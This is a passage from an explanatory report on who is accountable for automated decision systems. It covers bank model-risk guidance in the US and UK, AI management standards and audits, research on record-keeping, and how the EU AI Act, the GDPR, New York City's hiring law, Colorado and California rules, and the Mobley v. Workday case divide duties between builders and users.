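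For a bank buying software to score loan applicants, the arrangements would work roughly like this.

| Stage | Owner | Independent checker | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | States what the model is for and obtains the vendor's test results | Reviews the evidence, and can reject the model | Reasons for the choice, and an entry in the bank's inventory of models |
| Introduction | Makes sure staff install and use it properly | Tests it before first use, and can limit what staff use it for | Names of those responsible, restrictions, date of the next check |
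| Use | Watches results and reports problems | Reviews it at least once a year | Outcomes, and every case where staff overrode the score |
| Change | Reports the new version | Validates any material change before staff rely on it | What changed and who approved it |
| Retirement | Has a replacement ready in case the vendor withdraws the product | Confirms that the inventory is accurate | Entry kept for recently retired models |

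The retired entry is easy to overlook, but a rejected applicant may complain months after the bank has switched to another product.

The checker's work had to amount to "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve and OCC thought depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who lacks influence may find problems that nobody fixes, and one with the wrong incentives, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date, may never report them. The agencies did not think a model's users could replace this challenge, because users rarely question results that benefit them. A loan officer paid per loan will complain about a model that refuses good customers, but probably not about one that accepts bad ones.

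An organisation can use staff overrides to judge the model as well as to decide individual cases. If staff override the model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. This is a better use of overrides than only making staff justify them, which is what the Austrian employment service did.

A bought-in model had to meet the same principles as one built in-house. The agencies expected vendors to supply test results and explain where their product worked badly, but the bank still had to validate its own use of the model. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could change one input at a time and see how the score changed, or compare the scores with another model's. The letting agency with nine staff could likewise enter the same applicant twice with different incomes. If the version with the higher income scored lower, the agency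 could ask its vendor why.

The board of directors was ultimately responsible but normally delegated the work to senior managers, who reported back on individual models and on their combined risk. The combined risk matters because models can share a weakness. If a bank's mortgage, card and overdraft models all use Equifax data, one coding error at Equifax can affect all three, but each owner sees only one model.

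### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and a third bank supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge but is much less specific about who does what.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Each model's owner is ultimately accountable for its use and performance | Banks benefit from clear roles and from identifying who is responsible for key activities, with no mention of a model owner |
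| Inventory | Banks should keep one that includes the names of those responsible | Keeping one is "common industry practice", and names are not mentioned |
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in building or using the model | Challengers need enough independence to be objective, and rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Frequency | Review at least once a year | Depends on the model |
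| Board | Ultimately responsible, and receives regular reports | No role specified |
| Vendor's model | Vendor supplies evidence, and the bank validates its own use | Bank, or an outside party, validates it, although the vendor may withhold code and data |

Large banks have spent years building the older arrangements and will probably keep most of them. But the new text gives a bank less reason to make one person accountable, because a chart listing five people beside a model could count as clear roles. The older term, "owner", pointed to a single person.

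Supervisors will not criticise banks merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

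The April text does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. In November the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of such systems. It calls them "super intelligence", a term that here covers everything US law had called artificial intelligence. One of the framework's six pillars is oversight, meaning who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. The framework also ranks risk by consequences more than by technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only helps with drafting. This seems a sounder basis than the April definition, which leaves out many simple rules however much harm they could do. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the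 framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner may therefore ask who is accountable for a lending agent, but the framework itself does not require the bank to have appointed anyone.

### Relief for small banks

Regulators had already begun to relax the rules for community banks, which the OCC defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets. The OCC's October bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2025), clarified that these banks need not validate their models every year. SR 11-7 had called for a yearly review, but described full validation only as good practice "at some fixed interval", which some had taken to mean annually. As a result, even small, simple banks did full validations every year, or hired modelling teams in case a vendor's product failed, whether or not their risks justified it. The OCC said it would no longer criticise a community bank solely for how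 often or how widely it validated its models, if the bank's choice was reasonable.

The 2026 guidance goes further and generally does not apply to banks of that size unless they have significant exposure to model risk, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies reason that such banks typically have internal controls suited to their size. They may be right, but they published no figures to support this, and the low rates of checking at independent American hospitals are a reason for doubt.

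Small banks may still face questions from state regulators. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### A named senior manager in the UK

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Under its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, the board should approve a policy on model risk and appoint an accountable individual to implement it, according to the PRA's *Overview of the principles*. That individual should hold a Senior Management Function, a senior post whose holders the regulators approve individually.

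This senior manager answers for the bank's whole framework, whereas the American model owner answered for one model. A bank could sensibly have both, because the owner who sees the loan-scoring model every day may not control a budget, and the senior manager who can find money for testing may never have seen the model.

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) applies only to firms with approval to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Many smaller lenders are not covered, which is now also true in the United States.

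### Arrangements outside banking

Organisations in other industries can adopt a general standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. The standard requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities and make them known. Its controls include a way for staff to report concerns and the division of responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers, but an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so it does not show that a particular system makes good decisions.

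The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. Under the framework, organisations should document roles and lines of communication, and executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It recommends involving assessors who did not build the system, and assigning someone to switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways. Organisations should also keep an inventory of their AI systems, plan for failures in suppliers' systems, and have a process for retiring a system safely. Each organisation chooses who does these tasks, and NIST's later workshops on monitoring also left that question open.

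Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, turned independent checking into a procedure. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they designed it for auditors who belong to the company but not to the team building the product. The audit takes place before launch and has five stages:

- Scoping: the auditors review what the product is for and whom it might harm.
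- Mapping: they identify the people involved and interview them about how the team really works.
- Collecting documents: they gather records of the data, the model and the team's design decisions, and note what is missing.
- Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
- Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree with the team on what it must fix.

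The third stage is especially useful for finding accountability gaps, because a missing document often means that nobody was assigned to write it. The procedure is deliberately slow. The researchers acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests. These auditors can see code and data that an outsider might never obtain, but the company decides whether to launch. The researchers demonstrate the method on hypothetical products, so the paper does not show how often a real company would delay a launch because of an audit's findings.

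### What record-keeping does to the work

All these arrangements depend on records. The best evidence on how organisations keep them comes from *Accountability Capture* by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. They asked who had designed the systems and who operated them, and respondents could choose several answers.

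| Who designed the system | Share | Who operates it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the organisation | 65% | People in the organisation | 91% |
| Contractors or consultants | 41% | Other businesses | 39% |
| A company hired to build it | 32% | Consumers | 19% |
| A supplier of general-purpose commercial systems | 30% | Government, public bodies or charities | 14% |
| Open-source developers | 17% | | |

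If everyone answered both questions, staff in at least 26 of the 100 organisations operated a system that nobody in their organisation had helped to design. Those staff would depend on someone else's records to understand it.

In 87% of the organisations, the system recorded information automatically, and 47% also kept some records by hand. At 82%, someone in-house was responsible for making sure people followed the record-keeping rules. Only 15% of respondents thought their organisation was failing to record something it should, and 16% had found problems such as missing or irrelevant details. These results are more reassuring than those of the Dutch audits, possibly because the respondents were judging their own employers and nobody examined the records.

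Records also change the work they describe. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture", adapting an idea Philip Agre put forward in 1993. To track an activity by computer, an organisation has to break it into units the computer can store and get people to work in those units. Suppose the recruitment agency's software makes staff choose one of five reasons whenever they reject a match. A recruiter whose real reason is a hunch about the candidate's last employer will pick the nearest option. After a year, some of the recorded reasons will be untrue, and recruiters may have started to look for faults in candidates that fit the list.

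The same records can be used to watch staff. Among respondents, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, while 31% said it kept them for legal or regulatory reasons. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling", and others had seen colleagues become depressed or less active. Some monitoring is reasonable, since an organisation has to record what recruiters do to find out whether they ignore the software's warnings. But a recruiter who expects every override to count against her will make fewer of them, and some of the overrides she avoids would have exposed a fault in the software.

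Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One said people had made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. An auditor who saw only the altered version would have found nothing wrong. Chappidi and colleagues also describe "coffee badging", in which employees required to work at the office tap in, stay briefly and leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, which meant also recording when people left.

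However, 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. One said employees had become more serious about documenting what mattered. The researchers recruited people with software experience through a paid online panel, and most had five years' experience or less. The survey therefore shows that these effects occur, but not how common they are among organisations in general.

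### A name without power

A named owner may be little more than a scapegoat. Suppose a bank makes a junior analyst the owner of its loan-scoring model but gives her no budget for testing and no power to suspend it. If the model wrongly refuses hundreds of people, her managers can blame her because the inventory lists her as the owner. Her position would resemble that of the Arkansas assessors, except that the bank would have recorded her as responsible in advance.

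A senior owner of the system cannot easily plead a lack of authority, but still depends on what others report and may not hear about a fault until it has done harm. A less senior owner's appointment should state what she can spend, whether she can suspend the model, and who decides if a colleague objects. If she asks for an accuracy test and her manager refuses, both the request and the refusal should go on file. A RACI chart would show only her name, but these records would let a later investigator see who made the decision.

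This protection works only if the employer keeps honest records and someone independent reads them. An employer looking for a scapegoat may not ensure either. But naming no owner would not protect the analyst, since managers can blame whoever was working most closely with the system when it failed. The objection is a much better reason to give owners real authority than to have no owners.

### Paperwork and the cost of checkers

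Records can also take the place of the checking they are supposed to document. The community banks that validated simple models every year may have kept complete records but learned little, and the staff who altered data before an audit made their records misleading. More documentation would not have solved either problem.

SR 11-7 suggested judging validators' influence by how often their work led to changes in models or in how staff used them. A manager could apply this test by asking a checker for the last three changes that resulted from a check. A checker with no examples may be overseeing an excellent system, but is more likely to be approving it without proper scrutiny. To discourage temporary alterations, the organisation can have the software log every change to the data and let the checker choose the dates to check at random.

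For small firms, the harder problem is paying for a separate checker. SR 11-7 allowed developers and users to do some of the validation themselves, provided an independent person reviewed it critically and did some additional work. This costs much less than repeating all of the validation.

Suppose the recruitment agency's vendor reports 40 test results, five of which are wrong, and an owner who had no part in the project repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random. The owner has about a 78% chance of finding at least one wrong result. Repeating only four tests would give a 43% chance. If only one of the 40 results were wrong, repeating ten tests would find it a quarter of the time. Repeating the vendor's tests would not reveal that it had never tested an important group, such as older candidates. The owner would have to ask which groups were missing, which requires knowledge of the agency's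 candidates but no programming.

### Whether errors fall

There is much better evidence that these arrangements assign duties to named people than that they reduce errors. The American agencies based their 2026 revision on supervisory experience and industry feedback. They did not publish a comparison of model errors before and after banks adopted SR 11-7, or between banks that followed it closely and banks that did not. Chappidi and colleagues recorded positive changes, including better compliance and efficiency, but respondents reported these themselves and the researchers did not measure wrong decisions.

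Individual cases suggest that an independent checker can help but may not review thoroughly enough to catch a serious fault. In Arkansas, an independent check could well have caught the diabetes omission before it affected anyone's care. At JPMorgan Chase, independent reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a derivatives portfolio in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was published. The bank's task force later reported that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank lost about $6 billion on the portfolio that year, although the spreadsheet error was only one of several causes.

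The $30 billion threshold may eventually allow a better comparison. Researchers could follow banks just above and just below it for several years, and record how many faults each group finds and how long it takes to correct them. They would need to examine the models directly, because a bank that stops checking will report fewer faults. They may also find little difference, since the guidance is not enforceable above or below the threshold and few banks are close to it.

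An organisation can test its own checker more quickly by planting errors. The recruitment agency could copy 50 past matches into a test file, change five of the scores, and ask the owner who does the checking to review the file in the usual way. If the owner finds none of the five, the agency has learned in an afternoon, and without harming any candidates, that its check does not work.

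## What the law assigns to builders and users

Much of the advice on owners, checkers and records is voluntary, so an employer that never tests its hiring software may not be breaking any rule. Lawmakers who want to make such duties compulsory must assign them to the company that builds a system, the organisation that uses it, or both. The European Union chose both, and New York City chose the user. A federal court in California is considering how far much older laws make a builder liable for hiring decisions.

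### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a deployer as an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark (European Commission, *Article 3*). Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six main kinds of actor, including importers and distributors, but most of the duties relevant here fall on providers and deployers.

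Those duties mainly concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring and credit assessment. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The provider cannot make this argument if the system profiles people, as a program that ranks applicants does.

The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, which excludes programs that simply carry out rules written by people. It might therefore not have applied to the formula that set home-care hours in Arkansas.

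### What a deployer must do

The table summarises a deployer's main duties from the European Commission's *Article 26* and adds what each leaves open.

| Subject | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The overseer may be the person who chose the system |
| Input data | Make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative | Applies only as far as the deployer controls the data |
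| Monitoring | Follow the provider's instructions, report risks and suspend use if the system appears dangerous | The instructions may not call for comparing results with outcomes |
| Logs | Keep them for at least six months | Applies only to logs under the deployer's control |
| Information | Tell workers before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps to decide about them | Article 26 does not require a complaints channel |

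The oversight duty addresses one kind of accountability gap. An employer could not comply by making a recruiter responsible for oversight and then forbidding her to depart from the ranking. Under Article 14, providers must also design high-risk systems so that an overseer can disregard a result or stop the system. The Act's requirement of support may matter as much as its requirement of authority. An adviser who is allowed to overrule a score but has no time to write the required justification arguably lacks that support.

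Article 26 does much less to ensure that oversight is independent. An owner of a small firm who chose the software can also oversee it, and nobody else has to check her work. Monitoring also depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If they tell an employer to watch for crashes and missing entries, the employer can follow them faithfully without ever finding out whether the people it hired did their jobs well.

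Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control. If a third company hosts the software and the contract doesn't settle who controls the logs, the provider and the deployer might each argue that it doesn't, which could leave neither with a duty to keep them.

The Act also does not require deployers to name anyone as accountable for a system. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act prescribes no particular internal governance and does not require an AI officer. Providers of high-risk systems must have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, but deployers have no equivalent duty.

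Article 27, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, places further duties on some deployers. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and describe their arrangements for oversight, internal governance and complaints. These duties apply to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but not to ordinary private employers.

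### How a user becomes a provider

A firm that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, though it will probably think of itself as a user. For example, an employer with 30 staff that commissions a tool to rank job applicants and launches it on its careers page under the firm's name is both the provider and the deployer, even if it employs no programmers. *Actors*, by the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator RTR, confirms that a company can be a provider by commissioning a system.

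The employer would then have to ensure that the tool meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and documentation. It would also have to run a quality management system, register the tool in an EU database and correct faults. Before launch, the tool would need a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The 30-person firm would therefore assess its own tool.

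These duties cost far more per customer when a tool is built for only one. If the testing and paperwork for a hiring tool cost €30,000, a vendor with 200 customers could recover that by charging each €150, while an employer with a custom-built tool would pay the full amount.

The employer could instead ask the vendor to supply the tool under the vendor's own name, which would normally make the vendor the provider. If the tool has no brand and only the employer's staff see it, the provider is harder to identify, because the definition does not explain what counts as a firm's own name.

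Article 25 deals with users who start with somebody else's finished system. They become providers in three situations:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system. RTR takes the view that this applies whatever the contract says about who has the duties.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, in a way that its provider had not planned for in the original assessment.
- They change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

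A small firm could easily do the last of these by accident. If an office manager starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the firm probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

Under Article 25, the original provider must then help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, and the small firm would then be responsible for documenting a model it cannot examine. A firm that understood this would stop ranking applicants with the chatbot, which may be what lawmakers intended, but the office manager has probably never heard of the rule.

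A firm that commissions its own tool has more protection. Under the same article, a provider and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. In 2026 lawmakers made breaches of this duty, and of the original provider's duty to help, punishable by a fine.

### A later start and lighter paperwork

As of December 2026, none of the duties in Articles 16, 25, 26 and 27 apply yet. They were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

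| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, most prohibited practices and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Already apply |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay came about partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The European Commission published draft guidelines in May on which systems count as high-risk (NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act*).

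Even after December 2027, the rules will not apply to every system. If a vendor first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements, and private employers can use it without taking on the duties in Article 26. The exemption ends if the vendor significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of older systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption spares firms from rebuilding software they bought in good faith, but it also gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and put off redesigns.

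Small firms get several concessions, nearly all for providers. A small provider may use a simplified form of technical documentation, and may run a simpler quality management system if it has no partner or linked companies. Its maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while a large company's is the higher of the two. For most breaches the limits are €15 million and 3%, so a small provider with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

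The main relief for small deployers concerns training. Since July 2026, employers have had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Article 26 has no exemption for small firms. That seems right for the oversight duty, because being wrongly rejected by a tool harms an applicant as much at a firm of nine people as at a large one.

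Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are largely cosmetic and only provide more time. The concessions support part of that argument, since they shorten the forms that a small provider fills in, but the provider still has to test the same system.

### Controllers, processors and the SCHUFA judgment

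EU data-protection law already applies to systems that use personal data, whatever technique they rely on. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of the duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. The controller must have a legal basis for using the data, keep the data accurate, and answer people who ask to see or correct their records. If a processor handles data on the controller's behalf, Article 28 requires a contract that binds the processor to the controller's documented instructions and allows the controller to audit it.

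A small employer has a legal right to inspect a vendor that acts as its data processor, even if it could never have negotiated that right. The right covers how the vendor handles data but not the quality of its scores, and the employer may have nobody to carry out an inspection.

The roles in the two laws do not match, as the example of an employer with a hiring tool shows.

| Arrangement | Roles under the AI Act | Roles under the GDPR |
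|---|---|---|
| The employer buys a finished tool under the vendor's brand | The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer | The employer is the controller. The vendor is usually a processor, and a controller for any purposes of its own |
| The employer has a tool built and uses it under its own name | The employer is both provider and deployer, and the vendor is a supplier | As above |
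| The employer ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot | The employer is the deployer and probably also the provider | The employer is the controller. The chatbot company's role depends on what it does with the data |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The article does not expressly cover cases where one company produces a score and another acts on it.

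The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case, C-634/21, in December 2023. A bank in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, it told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

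The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. In that case, the agency owes the explanation that people can demand about automated decisions. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. The bank would have made the decision but generally could not have explained the score, while the agency knew how it had calculated the score but would not have owed the woman an explanation because it would have made no decision.

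The judges did not say how heavily a recipient must rely on a score for it to count. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below 600 clearly draws strongly on it, but one that treats it as one of several factors might not. The applicant usually cannot tell which kind of lender she has dealt with. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores job applicants, if employers reject low scorers without reading their applications. But a vendor that calculates scores only on an employer's instructions is probably just a processor, so the applicant's claim would be against the employer.

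### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, places duties on employers and employment agencies. They may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. On this point the city's law is stricter than the AI Act, under which the provider of a hiring tool does its own assessment.

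The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

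Compliance appears to be low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit results from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers do not conclude that the rest broke the law. Many may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that has wrongly decided it is exempt from one that uses no such tool.

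A New York State Comptroller audit of enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that the city was unlikely to find out which companies were complying. The department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

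Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law, because applicants learn about a tool mainly from the notice, which a non-compliant employer doesn't post. New York's experience is therefore evidence against letting users decide whether the law covers them and then waiting for complaints, but it is much weaker evidence against placing duties on users in general.

### Colorado and California

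Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It would have excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the most demanding paperwork. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Other state and federal anti-discrimination laws still apply.

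Colorado's new AI law still covers both developers and deployers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. It requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). Some of the disclosures concern "adverse outcomes", which include refusals and decisions that give someone materially worse pay or prices. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers that use such tools for hiring, promotion, pay or performance management to work out which ones the law covers.

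Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, provided the state's attorney general finishes the rules it requires by then (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could also delay it. The new law may require a deployer to tell a rejected applicant that software influenced the decision, but it no longer gives anyone a specific duty to look for discrimination before it happens.

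California has two sets of rules. Its civil rights regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025 and apply to employers with five or more employees. They require employers to keep relevant records for four years and clarify that a company that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent. They do not require bias testing, but a court may consider whether an employer did any, so even a small employer has reason to ask its vendor for test results.

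The other set comes from the state's privacy agency and applies to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people before using automated technology to make significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, and explain on request how they used the technology. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business can avoid them by giving the decision to a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition could encourage businesses to give staff real authority, or to claim on paper that they have it.

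### Mobley v. Workday

American anti-discrimination laws date mostly from the 1960s and cover employers, employment agencies and, as written, employers' agents. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

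Workday argued that it was not covered because it only sold software and its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as its customers' agent. He alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional work of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants according to the employer's instructions.

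Her reasoning also addressed the gap that would arise if the law did not cover vendors. If a vendor deliberately built a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and did not tell the employers that bought it, an applicant could not hold the employers liable for intentional discrimination, because they did not intend to discriminate. The applicant could not hold the vendor liable either.

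In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The court's rulings do not establish that Workday's tools discriminated, and other courts need not follow rulings from a single trial court. If the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent succeeds, it will not release employers from liability, because an agent's liability adds to theirs.

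### Duties on the user, the builder or both

The user decides whether to deploy the system, deals with the people it affects, and can switch it off. Rejected applicants know which employer they applied to but usually not whose software it used. Making the user answerable also discourages organisations from buying software to shift blame to a vendor. Rite Aid's failures show how much harm a user can do even when vendors have disclosed their product's limits. But a user often can't see how the system works. If 500 small firms buy the same tool, a law that applies only to users either makes them pay for 500 tests or leaves them all relying on the vendor's claims.

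If 500 firms use the same hiring tool, a duty on its builder would require only one test for common faults, and one repair could help applicants to all of them. This also suits small users, who would pay a share of the testing and repair costs through the tool's price. But the builder doesn't know how each customer will use the tool. A vendor can test a hiring program on thousands of past applications and still miss that one employer's recruiters never look past the top ten candidates. Some vendors are also tiny, and heavy duties could leave the market to the largest.

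Dividing the duties between builders and users lets each side do what it knows how to do. This costs more in total and takes longer to write into law, as the EU's delays show. It can also recreate the problem of shared duties, where each side leaves the work to the other, especially when a duty depends on who "controls" the data or the logs.

Nobody can yet compare the three designs by results. Of these hiring laws, only New York City's has a published study of compliance. Colorado repealed its broader law before it took effect, and the AI Act's main duties are a year away. There are better arguments for dividing the duties, with the builder doing most of the technical work when its customers are small. The AI Act generally does this for finished products, but a 30-person employer that commissions a custom tool can take on the provider's duties because it put its name on the tool. It would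 be better to make the contract developer jointly responsible for testing and documentation, since it wrote the software. The employer would still be responsible for the purpose it chose and the records it supplied.
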